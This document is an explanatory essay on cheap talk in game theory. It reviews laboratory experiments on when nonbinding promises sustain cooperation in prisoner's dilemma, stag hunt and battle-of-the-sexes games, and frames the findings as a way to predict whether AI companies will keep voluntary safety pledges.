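# When Nonbinding Promises Sustain Cooperation, and What This Predicts for AI Companies' Safety Pledges

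## What cheap talk is, and the games used to study it

Rival AI companies have made public safety pledges, which state what they will or will not do but set no written penalty for breaking them. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Since at least the 1960s, researchers have tested when unenforced statements change what people do later, and their experiments offer some basis for predicting which pledges companies will keep.

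### What makes talk cheap

Economists call such statements cheap talk, meaning communication before a decision that is free to send, binds nobody and does not change the payoffs. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) used the term for "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication" between firms that were each considering entering a market with room for only one. "Nonverifiable" means that the listener cannot check the statement.

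Cheap talk has no direct effect on payoffs. But as Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*, it does affect them if people respond to it, so a speaker can have a selfish reason to tell the truth. In their example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer has one demanding job and one undemanding one. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she will say which one suits her, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor how well she does it, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, and the employer will learn nothing from the claim.

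In that second case, Sally might use a costly signal, such as taking a difficult degree. The degree is convincing evidence of her ability because a less able person would not find it worth the trouble. A contract works differently. Because a court can make the party who breaks it pay, signing one makes breaking the agreement less attractive.

Threats are harder to classify, because a threat is cheap talk only if the speaker would have no reason to carry it out. Farrell and Rabin imagine one prisoner telling another, "if you fink on me, I'll kill you". If the first prisoner really would do it, and the second believes him, the two are playing a different game, because informing would now get the second prisoner killed.

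### Two games for two players

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. This makes it stable, but every player may be worse off than they would be under some other combination. A game may also have several equilibria.

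Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared talk across several small games, and the two tables below give their payoffs in points. In each cell the first number goes to player 1 and the second to player 2. Their prisoner's dilemma looked like this:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 70, 70 | 10, 80 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 80, 10 | 40, 40 |

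If player 1 cares only about their own points, they do better by defecting, whatever player 2 does. If player 2 cooperates, defecting earns 80 points and cooperating earns 70. If player 2 defects, defecting earns 40 and cooperating earns 10. Player 2 faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 40 points each, when they could have had 70 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

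The stag hunt gets its name from a story about two hunters. Together they can bring down a stag, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing, while rabbits need no help from anyone. Duffy and Feltovich changed only the payoffs to the player who does not cooperate:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 70, 70 | 10, 55 |
| **Player 1 plays safe** | 55, 10 | 55, 55 |

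Here the selfish choice depends on the other player. Against a partner who cooperates, cooperating earns 70 and playing safe earns 55. Against a partner who plays safe, cooperating earns only 10 and playing safe still earns 55. So both cooperating is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both playing safe. (Strictly there is a third, in which each player chooses at random and cooperates three times in four.)

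Nobody is tempted to exploit a cooperative partner in this game, because they would lose 15 points by doing so. People avoid cooperating when they doubt their partner will cooperate. If player 1 thinks player 2 will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating earns 70*p* + 10(1 − *p*) points on average. This beats the safe 55 only if *p* is above three quarters, the "critical belief" for these payoffs.

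### The same problems in groups

Many agreements involve more than two parties, and both games have group versions. The public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma for groups, in which each member chooses how much to pay into a fund that benefits all. Suppose four people have $10 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they pay in and divides it equally among them. If all four pay in everything, each ends up with $20. But each dollar a member pays in returns only 50 cents to that member, and the other $1.50 goes to the rest of the group. If three people pay in everything and the fourth pays nothing, the fund doubles from $30 to $60 and each person receives $15. The fourth person also keeps the original $10 and so ends up with $25. A selfish player therefore pays in nothing whatever the others do, and a group of selfish players ends up with only the original $10 each.

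The weakest-link game, or minimum-effort game, is a stag hunt for groups in which the result depends on the member who does least. For example, if several farmers maintain a dyke, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Suppose four people each choose an effort of 1, 2 or 3. Each receives $2 for every unit of the *lowest* effort in the group and pays $1 for every unit of their own. If all choose 3, each earns $6 − $3 = $3. If all choose 1, each earns $2 − $1 = $1. If three choose 3 and one chooses 1, the three each lose $1 and the fourth still earns $1.

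Any level is a Nash equilibrium in this game if the whole group chooses it. If everyone chooses 3, a member who drops alone to 2 saves $1 but loses $2. If everyone chooses 1, a member who moves alone to 2 spends an extra $1 and gets nothing for it. All the members would prefer to be at 3, and each would choose it if sure that all the others would too.

### What theory predicts about talk

If player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma first says "I will cooperate", and player 2 believes it, player 2 still does better by defecting, getting 80 instead of 70. Player 1 also does better by defecting, whether or not player 2 believed the promise. Player 1 wants player 2 to cooperate either way, so a player who means to cheat has as much reason to make the promise as one who means to keep it. The promise therefore carries no information, and even if it did, it would not change the best reply. Farrell and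 Rabin ask whether two selfish players can talk their way out of the dilemma, and answer "Clearly not."

In the stag hunt, a promise to cooperate can be credible. Suppose again that player 1 says "I will cooperate" and that player 2 believes it. Player 2 now does best by cooperating, which earns 70 points instead of 55. Player 1, expecting this, also earns 70 by keeping the promise and 55 by breaking it. Neither player would gain by doing anything else, so it is an equilibrium for player 1 to keep the promise and for player 2 to believe it and cooperate.

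There is also an equilibrium in which messages have no effect. If player 2 ignores them, player 1 may as well talk at random, and if player 1 talks at random, player 2 is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a "babbling" equilibrium, and Farrell and Rabin note that every cheap-talk game has one. In a stag hunt with babbling, the players do whatever they would have done without talking, which may well be to play safe.

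Theorists' usual tools for ruling out implausible equilibria do not help with this. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford 1998) attributes this to the tools' reliance on payoffs alone, since cheap messages have no direct effect on payoffs. Farrell and Rabin appealed to language instead. People who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. When two colleagues are trying to agree on a restaurant, one could in theory treat the other's "I'm off to Eatery 2" as noise, but "people who think like that tend to eat alone." Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would also help coordination a good deal in the stag hunt, although Robert Aumann had argued that it could not help there. Logic alone does not settle which equilibrium people will reach, and this is a large part of why economists ran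 experiments.

### A typical experiment

Crawford described the standard experimental design. The experimenter publicly explains the rules of a simple game to a room of volunteers, so that everyone knows that everyone knows them. The experimenter then pairs the volunteers at random, using a computer or a shuffled stack of paper forms, and they do not learn whom they are playing. The experimenter pays them according to the points they score, avoids wording with moral overtones, and usually tells each of them the result after every round.

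Most such experiments last many rounds, because new players need time to understand the game and behaviour often takes a while to settle. Players keep changing partners, because someone who met the same partner every round might cooperate to earn cooperation in later rounds, and the experimenter could not separate that motive from the effect of the talk.

Players communicate through either fixed messages or free chat. With fixed messages, a player picks from a short list, often just the labels of the available choices, so the experimenter can count how many people did what they said they would. With free chat, players write or say more or less what they like. This is closer to ordinary life but harder to interpret, since one conversation may contain a promise, an argument for cooperating and some friendliness. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, suggested that talk might come in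 degrees, from anonymous computer signals through written notes to face-to-face conversation, and that breaking an agreement might seem worse the more personal the talk had been.

In each session of Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, 20 people, mostly University of Pittsburgh undergraduates, played each game on networked computers for ten rounds, with a different partner each round. The screen labeled the choices R1 and R2, or C1 and C2, and never used the words "cooperate" or "defect". From the second round on, the computer randomly picked one member of each pair to send a message naming the choice they intended to make. Senders knew from the instructions that they could then choose differently. Nobody sent messages in the control sessions. Each point was worth a 1% chance of winning a dollar that round, and people left with about $25 on average after roughly an hour.

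In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 22% of the time without messages and 40% of the time with them. Theory had predicted zero for both. In the stag hunt, messages raised the share of pairs making matching choices from 51% to 84%, but that share includes pairs in which both players played safe. Cooperation itself rose from 61% to 84%, though the rise was not statistically significant in Duffy and Feltovich's test.

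Charness found a larger effect when he ran the stag hunt in Barcelona, where senders marked their messages on slips of paper. The 84 people who played without messages cooperated 35% of the time, and the 66 who played with messages cooperated 91% of the time. In his prisoner's dilemma, 79% of messages promised cooperation, but only 10% of choices were cooperative. He did not run that game without messages, so the result does not show whether, or by how much, messages changed cooperation.

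The Barcelona figure is still far below the 40% from Pittsburgh, and the payoffs may explain much of the gap. In Barcelona, a player gained 30 points by cheating a cooperative partner, while mutual cooperation gave each player only 20 points more than mutual defection. In Pittsburgh, the corresponding figures were 10 and 30. Theory predicts the same behavior in both games because both are prisoner's dilemmas, but the temptation to cheat was much stronger in Barcelona. The subjects and the form of the messages also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

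This design is good at isolating the effect of talk. One group can send messages and the other can't, but both play the same game for the same money, so a reliable difference between them is good evidence that the messages caused it. The experimenter also sets the payoffs and therefore knows which game people are playing, which is often disputed outside the laboratory.

However, these experiments can provide weaker evidence than their number of decisions suggests, because people in the same session influence one another. Someone cheated by a partner in round two may be warier in round three, and may make later partners warier too. Charness therefore rematched people only within groups of six and, in his strictest tests, treated each group as a single observation. Counted this way, hundreds of decisions may amount to a handful of independent observations. Duffy and Feltovich ran only three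 sessions for each version of the stag hunt, so for some comparisons the lowest possible p-value (the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance) was 0.125, however clear the pattern.

Paying people by the point also doesn't guarantee that they care only about points. Some subjects may dislike lying or enjoy having cooperated. In Farrell and Rabin's reading of the evidence from prisoner's dilemmas with moderate stakes, people behave as if mutual cooperation brought a psychological reward on top of the money, large enough that each wants to cooperate if the other does. Such people are playing something closer to a stag hunt, even though the payoffs on the screen are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

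Experimenters also remove many features of real situations to get a clean comparison. Charness cautioned against assuming that laboratory behaviour is completely general, and suggested that reputation, among other things, might make coordination easier elsewhere. Anonymous strangers who meet once have no reputation to protect. They also decide alone, for small sums, knowing the exact payoffs. An experiment of this kind cannot by itself show how organisations behave when the sums are enormous and each has to guess what the others stand to gain.

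## Risk dominance and whether a promise can be believed

In Duffy and Feltovich's stag hunt, cooperating was the better choice only for a player who was at least 75% sure the partner would cooperate. Other stag hunts differ in how sure a player must be, and in what a player who intends to play safe would gain by promising to cooperate. Either difference might determine whether talk helps, and economists have run experiments to find out which one does.

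### How sure a cooperator has to be

Much of the debate concerns a stag hunt that the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1990:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Player 1 plays safe** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both cooperating is the "payoff-dominant" equilibrium, meaning the stable outcome that gives everyone more than any other stable outcome. Each player gets 9 there, and only 7 when both play safe. But suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating then earns 9*p* on average, since it earns nothing against a partner who plays safe. Playing safe earns 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*). So cooperating is worth it only if

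9*p* ≥ 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*)

which simplifies to 8*p* ≥ 7. The critical belief, the lowest probability of the other side cooperating at which cooperating is worth it, is therefore 7/8, or 87.5%. A player who is 80% sure of the partner still does better by playing safe, which earns 7.8 on average against 7.2.

An equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game is "risk-dominant" if its action is the best choice when the other player is equally likely to take either action. At those odds in Aumann's game, cooperating earns 4.5 on average and playing safe earns 7.5, so the risk-dominant equilibrium is for both to play safe. The same is true of any symmetric stag hunt whose critical belief is above one half.

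The critical belief depends on how much a player loses from each of two mistakes. A player who cooperates when the partner plays safe gets 0 instead of 7, a loss of 7 points. A player who plays safe when the partner cooperates gets 8 instead of 9, a loss of 1. Dividing the first loss by the sum of the two gives 7/8 again. Cooperating is risky in this sense when a player loses much more by wrongly trusting a partner than by wrongly playing safe.

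John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined both kinds of dominance, held in 1988 that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Their argument did not rely on the players talking, and they wrote that "free communication among the players in itself may not help." By 1995 Harsanyi had changed his mind. Charness quotes him as saying that Aumann's arguments had convinced him to use risk dominance alone.

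### Aumann's argument

Farrell and Rabin retell Aumann's game as a story about two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Suppose Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt stag, which is the cooperative choice. Aumann's argument then runs as follows:

1. Whatever Artemis means to do, she is better off if Calliope cooperates. If Artemis cooperates too, she gets 9 instead of 0. If she plays safe, she gets 8 instead of 7, because nobody competes with her for the rabbits.
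2. So if a promise makes Calliope even slightly more likely to cooperate, Artemis gains by making it, whether or not she means to keep it.
3. An Artemis who means to cooperate and an Artemis who means to play safe will therefore make the same promise.
4. Calliope can work this out. She learns from the promise only that Artemis wants her to cooperate, which she already knew from the payoffs.
5. Calliope should therefore do whatever she would have done if Artemis had kept quiet.

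An agreement is self-enforcing if the parties keep it out of self-interest alone. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate in this game "conveys no information about what the players will do", so he did not consider it self-enforcing.

The steps follow from one another, but they take Artemis's intention as given, and it may depend on how much she expects Calliope to trust her. Suppose she thinks her promise will raise the chance that Calliope cooperates from 50% to 80%. That is below the critical belief, so she plays safe, and the false promise raises her average payoff from 7.5 to 7.8. If she thinks it will raise the chance to 90%, she does better by keeping it, which earns her 8.1 on average, compared with 7.9 from playing safe. So selfish players lie in this game only if they expect a promise to make the other player more likely to cooperate, but not likely enough to make keeping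 it worthwhile. Trusting promises and ignoring them as babble are therefore both still equilibria, and Charness called both views of the game internally consistent.

Farrell had made a related point in 1988. He found Aumann's criticism "compelling" if Artemis chooses her action before her message, because she can then only consider which message would help her. If she speaks first, he thought "matters are rather unclear", because she still has to choose her action and would want to cooperate if Calliope believed her.

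### Self-committing and self-signalling messages

Farrell and Rabin distinguished two properties that make a statement of intent believable. A statement is self-committing when the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it, and self-signalling when the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true.

In their restaurant example, "I'm off to Eatery 2" is both self-committing and self-signalling. If the speaker's colleague believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe her, because they would eat apart. In Aumann's stag hunt, a promise to cooperate is self-committing, since a hunter whose partner believes it gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. But it is not self-signalling, since a hunter who plans to catch rabbits would also like her partner to believe it.

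A promise to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is neither self-signalling nor self-committing. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners in a joint venture get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. The promise is not self-signalling because a partner who means to slack gains 2 points if the other believes it. It is not self-committing because breaking a believed promise earns 8, while keeping it earns 7.

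Farrell and Rabin required a credible message to be self-committing, but left open whether it also had to be self-signalling. They acknowledged that Aumann's argument was strong, but still expected talk to help in the stag hunt. They observed that people seem to lie less and question one another's statements less than game theory suggests they should.

Farrell and Rabin also consider two firms that compete year after year. One tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Each would keep its output low as long as the other did. If both firms care enough about future profits, this is an equilibrium, so the proposal is self-committing. But a firm that meant to cheat would also want its rival to accept, because it would earn more until the rival noticed. Antitrust law nevertheless disapproves of competitors talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin thought that the experimental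 evidence and common sense generally supported the law. An AI company that proposed a joint slowdown would be in a similar position if it gained from its rivals' slowing whether or not it slowed itself.

### Risk and the motive to lie can come apart

Aumann's game has both a high critical belief and a motive to lie, so the two are easy to confuse. A small change to its payoffs removes the motive to lie and leaves most of the risk. Suppose a player who plays safe gets 7 against a cooperator and 8 against another safe player, with the other payoffs unchanged. Cooperating is now at least as good as playing safe only if 9*p* ≥ 7*p* + 8(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 0.8. But a player who means to play safe now wants the partner to play safe too, and loses a point if the partner believes a false promise to cooperate. The promise is therefore self-signalling as well as self-committing, but the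 listener still takes a large risk by cooperating.

Cooperation can also carry little risk even when players have a reason to lie about their intentions. Charness, citing Andreas Blume, gives a game with Aumann's payoffs except that a lone cooperator gets 6.9 instead of 0. Cooperating alone now pays only 0.1 less than playing safe, and the critical belief falls to 1/11, or about 9%. A player who plays safe still gets 8 if the other player cooperates and 7 otherwise, so the reason to lie is the same as before.

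| Game | Critical belief | Safe player's or defector's gain if the partner believes a false promise | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (joint venture) | None is high enough | 2 | No | No |
| Aumann's stag hunt | 87.5% | 1 | Yes | No |
| Same, with lone cooperator's payoff raised to 6.9 | 9% | 1 | Yes | No |
| Same, with safe payoffs changed to 7 and 8 | 80% | −1 | Yes | Yes |

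Some payoff changes affect both the risk of cooperating and the motive to lie. Raising what a safe player gets against a cooperator, for example, makes both playing safe and lying more attractive. An experiment that compares two games differing in this payoff cannot show which effect changed people's behaviour.

### Raising the risk while people can talk

Charness avoided this problem in his Barcelona experiment by running three versions of the stag hunt. In each, one member of each pair could send a written message before either chose. Players got 90 points each if both cooperated and 70 each if both played safe, and a player who played safe against a cooperator got 80. A sender who planned to play safe therefore always gained 10 points if a false promise persuaded the other player to cooperate. The versions differed only in the payoff to a player who cooperated alone.

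| Lone cooperator's payoff | Critical belief | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 40% | 90% |
| 10 | 86% | 35% | 92% |
| 0 | 88% | 29% | 91% |

Without messages, people cooperated less in the riskier versions, though the differences were not significant when Charness counted each group of six as one observation. They also played safe more often over time, with both players doing so in 30% of pairs in the first two rounds and 55% in the last two. With messages, cooperation was about 90% in all three versions. Only 11 groups played with messages, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of risk, but cooperation did not collapse in the riskier versions.

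Aumann was right that almost everyone would send the same message, since 315 of the 330 messages promised cooperation. Receivers could hardly use such uniform messages to tell honest senders from dishonest ones. The messages still changed what people did, perhaps because each promise gave both players a reason to expect the better equilibrium. Senders kept 94% of their promises, so in every group a receiver who cared only about points did best by believing them.

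Charness used the prisoner's dilemma to check whether people were simply reluctant to break their written word. They were not, at least when breaking it earned them more. Senders kept only 10% of their promises to cooperate, and receivers who got such a promise cooperated 8% of the time.

### Choosing first and speaking second

To test Farrell's point about order, Charness had another 36 people play the version in which a lone cooperator got 10. This time senders marked their choice before they received a message form, and everyone knew this. Senders could then tell the truth or lie about what they had chosen.

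Cooperation fell to 47%, about half its level when the message came first. Results varied widely among the six groups. Two cooperated almost throughout, two soon settled on playing safe, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. People cooperated after every promise in one group, but after only 3 of 46 promises in another. Charness's strictest test found a significant difference between these results and those of the groups whose messages came first, but not between these results and those without any messages. Less strict tests suggested that the messages still helped a little.

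His counts also show that Aumann's third step holds only in part. In 63 of the 95 cases where senders had already chosen to play safe, they claimed to have cooperated. In the other 32 they told the truth, although a successful lie would have earned them more. The messages therefore carried some information, and senders cooperated 57% of the time when they said they had, compared with 47% overall. But the critical belief in this version was 86%, so a claim to have cooperated was on average far too weak a reason to cooperate in return.

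In theory, it makes no difference whether the sender speaks before or after choosing, because the receiver cannot see the choice either way. Charness suggested that speaking after choosing may make the sender's self-interest more obvious. He added that sophisticated players might behave the same way in both orders, and that speaking second may be more realistic in some economic settings. Outside the laboratory, speakers have often already chosen by the time they speak.

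### Adding a motive to lie

Clark, Kay and Sefton's *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997; journal version 2001) tested Aumann's argument at the University of Manchester. It compared a stag hunt in which a player who planned to choose the safe option had nothing to gain from lying (Game I) with one in which that player could gain by lying (Game II). The 160 participants played in sessions of 20, for ten rounds, with a different partner each round. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer and saw each other's answers. The researchers ran every condition in 1994 and again in 1996, and found no significant difference between the years.

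They later added two sessions of Game III, one with talk and one without. In that game, a player who chose the safe action would lose by lying about it. In all three games, each player got 1,000 points if both cooperated, and a player who cooperated alone got nothing.

| | Game I | Game II | Game III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing safe against a cooperator | 800 | 900 | 700 |
| Both playing safe | 800 | 700 | 900 |
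| Gain from a successful lie | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| Critical belief | 80% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Messages promising cooperation | 85.5% | 81% | 51.5% |
| Agreements to cooperate that both players kept | 137 of 148 | 32 of 130 | 18 of 25 |

Without talk, pairs rarely cooperated in either game (2% of the time in Game I and 5.5% in Game II). Talk raised joint cooperation to 70% in Game I but only to 18.5% in Game II. The share of pairs in which one player cooperated and the other played safe fell from 30% to 13.5% in Game I but rose from 27% to 47% in Game II.

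People made about as many promises in Game II as in Game I but broke them for different reasons. In Game I, three quarters of the players who promised to cooperate and then played safe had just learned that their partner intended to play safe. In Game II, about a quarter had. The rest broke their word to someone who had made the same promise. When both players promised to cooperate, each did so 96% of the time in Game I and 50% in Game II. Given that record, a selfish player in Game II did best by promising to cooperate and then playing safe.

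This looks like strong support for Aumann, and Clark and colleagues read it that way. But Game II both gave players more reason to lie and was riskier, since the critical belief had risen from 80% to 87.5%.

In Game III, people could generally rely on what others told them. Pairs kept 21 of their 22 agreements to play safe and most of their agreements to cooperate. Yet nearly half of all messages announced safe play, and most people played safe. Playing safe together paid 900 of a possible 1,000 points. Based on how people responded to messages, Clark and colleagues calculated that announcing safe play was more profitable than announcing cooperation, and would have remained so unless the payoff for playing safe together fell to about 850. Honest talk can therefore help people settle on the worse equilibrium when the better one pays only slightly more.

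### The same payoffs in Barcelona

When Charness learned of the Manchester results, he tested Game II's payoffs on 24 of his own subjects, keeping his one-way written messages. All 120 messages promised cooperation, and both players cooperated in 101 of the 120 pairs (84%), compared with 18.5% in Manchester.

He also ran Game I's payoffs, which Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross had used in earlier experiments. Both players cooperated in only 72% of those pairs, mainly because senders who planned to play safe often said so. Of the 23 senders who played safe, 20 had announced it. With Game II's payoffs, all 13 senders who played safe had promised to cooperate. Senders thus responded to the motive to lie much as Aumann would have expected, but listeners did not become noticeably more suspicious. They cooperated after 92% of promises in Game II and 89% in Game I.

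Charness offered several possible reasons for the gap between the cities. Messages from both sides may be harder to interpret than a message from one side. People may trust handwriting more than a computer message, although his prisoner's dilemma results show that handwriting is not enough by itself. The two groups of students may also have started with different beliefs about what others believed. He did not think the data were enough to choose between these explanations.

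A later experiment makes the high Barcelona figures look less typical. In *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, Dugar and Shahriar (2018) found that fixed messages stating only an intention did not improve efficiency in their stag hunts. Free-form messages did, and most of them gave a reason for choosing the cooperative action. When they added a message containing a reason to the list of fixed messages, this worked as well as free writing. Perhaps a reason reassures the listener that the speaker understands why both would gain, while a bare promise does not.

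Whether the promise is self-committing also appears to matter in larger games. When Charness, Feri and colleagues had people play on networks, fixed messages were quite effective in a stag hunt but had little effect in an extended game whose best joint outcome was not an equilibrium. Players who could chat freely often reached that outcome anyway, which neither of Farrell and Rabin's two properties would predict.

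### What a wrong choice costs

Two games can have the same critical belief but differ in how much a player loses by choosing wrongly. Economists call the size of this loss the "optimization premium". Suppose that in both games, mutual cooperation gives each player 10 points and a lone cooperator gets 0. In the first game, playing safe always gives 8 points. In the second, it gives 9 against a cooperator and 4 against a safe player. The critical belief is 80% in both. But a player who is 60% sure that the partner will cooperate loses 2 points on average by cooperating in the first game, and only 1 point in the second.

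Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, varied the premium in stag hunts where players could not communicate. With a larger premium, players cooperated less often, were more likely to choose the best reply to what others were doing, and were more sensitive to the results of earlier rounds.

A follow-up, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, confirmed the first two effects but traced the drop in cooperation to how widely the payoffs from playing safe varied compared with those from cooperating. In the original games, this relative spread changed along with the premium. In the example above, the safe choice always pays 8 in one game and pays from 4 to 9 in the other. When the follow-up held the relative spread constant, a larger premium had no effect on how often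 people cooperated. Many more people played safe when the premium stayed the same and the safe choice became relatively steadier.

So the critical belief is an incomplete measure of risk, because people also seem to prefer a payoff they can count on. If people who can talk respond to earlier rounds in the same way, a few early broken promises could spread distrust faster where people lose more from a mistake.

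### High risk, a motive to lie, or both?

A selfish listener should cooperate if the rate at which speakers keep their promises is higher than the critical belief. Comparing the two numbers helps explain why talk worked in some of these games and failed in others. For Barcelona, the last column gives the share of senders who cooperated after promising to. For Manchester, it gives the share of players who cooperated after both had promised.

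| Stag hunt | Motive to lie? | Critical belief | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona, lone cooperator gets 50 | Yes | 67% | 96% |
| Barcelona, lone cooperator gets 10 | Yes | 86% | 96% |
| Same, but sender chooses before speaking | Yes | 86% | 57% |
| Barcelona, lone cooperator gets 0 | Yes | 88% | 89% |
| Barcelona, Game I payoffs | No | 80% | 97% |
| Barcelona, Game II payoffs | Yes | 88% | 89% |
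| Manchester, Game I | No | 80% | 96% |
| Manchester, Game II | Yes | 88% | 50% |
| Manchester, Game III | No | 75% | 84% |

Talk can produce cooperation even when cooperating is risky. In Manchester's Game I, people had to be 80% sure their partners would cooperate for it to be worth cooperating themselves, yet joint cooperation rose from 2% to 70% when they could talk. Talk can also work when speakers have a motive to lie. All three of Charness's original versions of the game gave speakers such a motive, and about nine in ten people cooperated when messages were sent before the choice.

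Cooperation is more fragile when a motive to lie is combined with a high critical belief. In both Barcelona games with a motive to lie and a critical belief of 7/8, senders kept 89% of their promises, barely more than the 87.5% that listeners needed to justify trusting them. A slightly less trusting group could fall below that threshold, and once listeners expect broken promises, senders have less reason to keep them. This may be what happened in Manchester. The samples are too small to show that the two features together caused the lower figure in Barcelona, but such a small margin would make results depend heavily on the students, the form of the message and the first few rounds.

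A better test of the motive to lie would hold the critical belief fixed. An experimenter could do this in Game II by adding 200 points to a player's payoff whenever the partner plays safe. A lone cooperator would then get 200, and two safe players would get 900 each. A player would still lose 700 points by wrongly trusting a partner and 100 by wrongly playing safe, so the critical belief would stay at 87.5%, but a player who planned to play safe would no longer gain anything from a false promise. Neither Charness nor Clark and colleagues ran that comparison, so the collapse of trust in Manchester could be due to the extra risk, the motive to lie or both.

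## One-way and two-way messages

Promises to cooperate may have worked better in Barcelona than in Manchester partly because only one member of each pair spoke in Barcelona, while both spoke in Manchester. In other experiments, promises from both members sometimes worked better than a promise from one, and sometimes worse.

Crawford explained this by distinguishing two uses of messages. Players can use them to settle on which of several acceptable outcomes to aim for, or to reassure a player who wants to cooperate but is afraid of being the only one.

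### Settling on one outcome

The standard example of the first job is the "battle of the sexes", a game named after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Two companies that both want a common technical standard, but would each like it to be their own, have much the same problem. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, illustrate the game with these payoffs:

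| | Player 2 insists | Player 2 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1 gives way** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player insists and the other gives way, but the players' positions are identical, so the payoffs don't indicate who should give way. In the third, both choose at random, insisting three times in four. They then reach one of the two good outcomes only 37.5% of the time and earn 0.75 each on average, which is less than either would get by giving way to a player who insists.

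*Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) tested four arrangements. In the first, nobody could send messages. In the second, one player could say which action they planned to take. In the third, both players could do so at once, and in the fourth, they could do so at once in three successive rounds of messages.

| Messages | Pairs that coordinated |
|---|---|
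| None | 48% |
| One-way | 95% |
| Two-way, one round | 55% |
| Two-way, three rounds | 63% |

(These are the rates that Ellingsen and Östling and Crawford report, except that Crawford puts the rate without messages at 41%.)

When only one player could send a message, the pair almost always ended up at the outcome that player preferred. Giving way was the listener's best reply, since insisting would have earned nothing. When both players could send messages, both could announce that they would insist, which left them in the same position as if neither had spoken.

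Farrell's 1987 model shows why extra rounds help so little. He assumed that players act on the first pair of announcements that fit together, and choose at random if they never get one. With the payoffs above and a single round, each player would announce "I will insist" 90% of the time, hoping that the other will back down. That round raises coordination only from 37.5% to about 49%, and further rounds never raise it above 50%. Crawford thought the laboratory results were very close to Farrell's predictions.

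The single speaker does not have to be one of the players. Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio in which the players could not communicate but received a public, nonbinding suggestion about which equilibrium to play. When the game had three equally good and equally fair equilibria, a suggestion raised coordination from 40% to 98%. Players followed suggestions of inefficient or unfair equilibria no more than a quarter of the time.

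### Reassuring a partner

In the stag hunt, both players prefer the same outcome, so a single speaker has no dispute to settle, but each doubts that the other will cooperate. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) includes a stag hunt that Clark and colleagues later reused as Game I. Cooperating pays 1,000 if the partner also cooperates and nothing otherwise, while playing safe always pays 800.

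Both players cooperated in 0% of pairs without messages, 53% with one-way messages and 91% with two-way messages. In the battle of the sexes, by contrast, one-way messages worked better than two-way messages.

If only one player in this game promises to cooperate, she still has to be at least 80% sure the listener believes her, because she gets nothing if he plays safe. If he promises too, she has some evidence of what he will do.

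Ellingsen and Östling worked this out in more detail by assuming that people think only a few steps ahead. In their model, a "level-1" player assumes that the other player acts at random and is honest about it. A "level-2" player assumes that the other player is at level 1, and so on. All players tell the truth unless they would gain by lying.

They applied the model to Aumann's stag hunt. A level-1 player who is the only speaker expects the listener to act at random, so she plays safe and says so, and the listener plays safe too. A level-2 speaker expects to be believed, so she promises to cooperate and does. If both players speak, a level-1 player paired with someone at a higher level hears a promise, believes it and cooperates, so some pairs cooperate that would have played safe with one-way talk. But when two level-1 players both speak, they announce their choices at random, each acts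 on what the other announced, and their actions mismatch half the time. Two-way talk gives higher payoffs on average if fewer than two thirds of people are at level 1.

The 1992 study also included a second type of coordination game, with a "cooperative" action. If both players took this action, both would be paid well, but either could gain by switching to another. In this game, one-way messages led more pairs to the better equilibrium, while two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures. Two-way messages therefore did better in only one of the two types of game, although the study is best known for favouring them.

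### Later stag hunts

Later experiments have not consistently found that two-way messages work better than one-way messages in the stag hunt. Ellingsen and Östling cite a 2005 experiment by Burton, Loomes and Sefton, with somewhat different relative payoffs, in which one-way messages did better. *Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024) found the same with American adults recruited online, who played 15 rounds with changing partners. The table gives the share of pairs in which both players cooperated, using only the last five rounds for Agranov.

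| Stag hunt | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 53% | 91% |
| Clark and colleagues, same payoffs as Cooper | not run | 70% |
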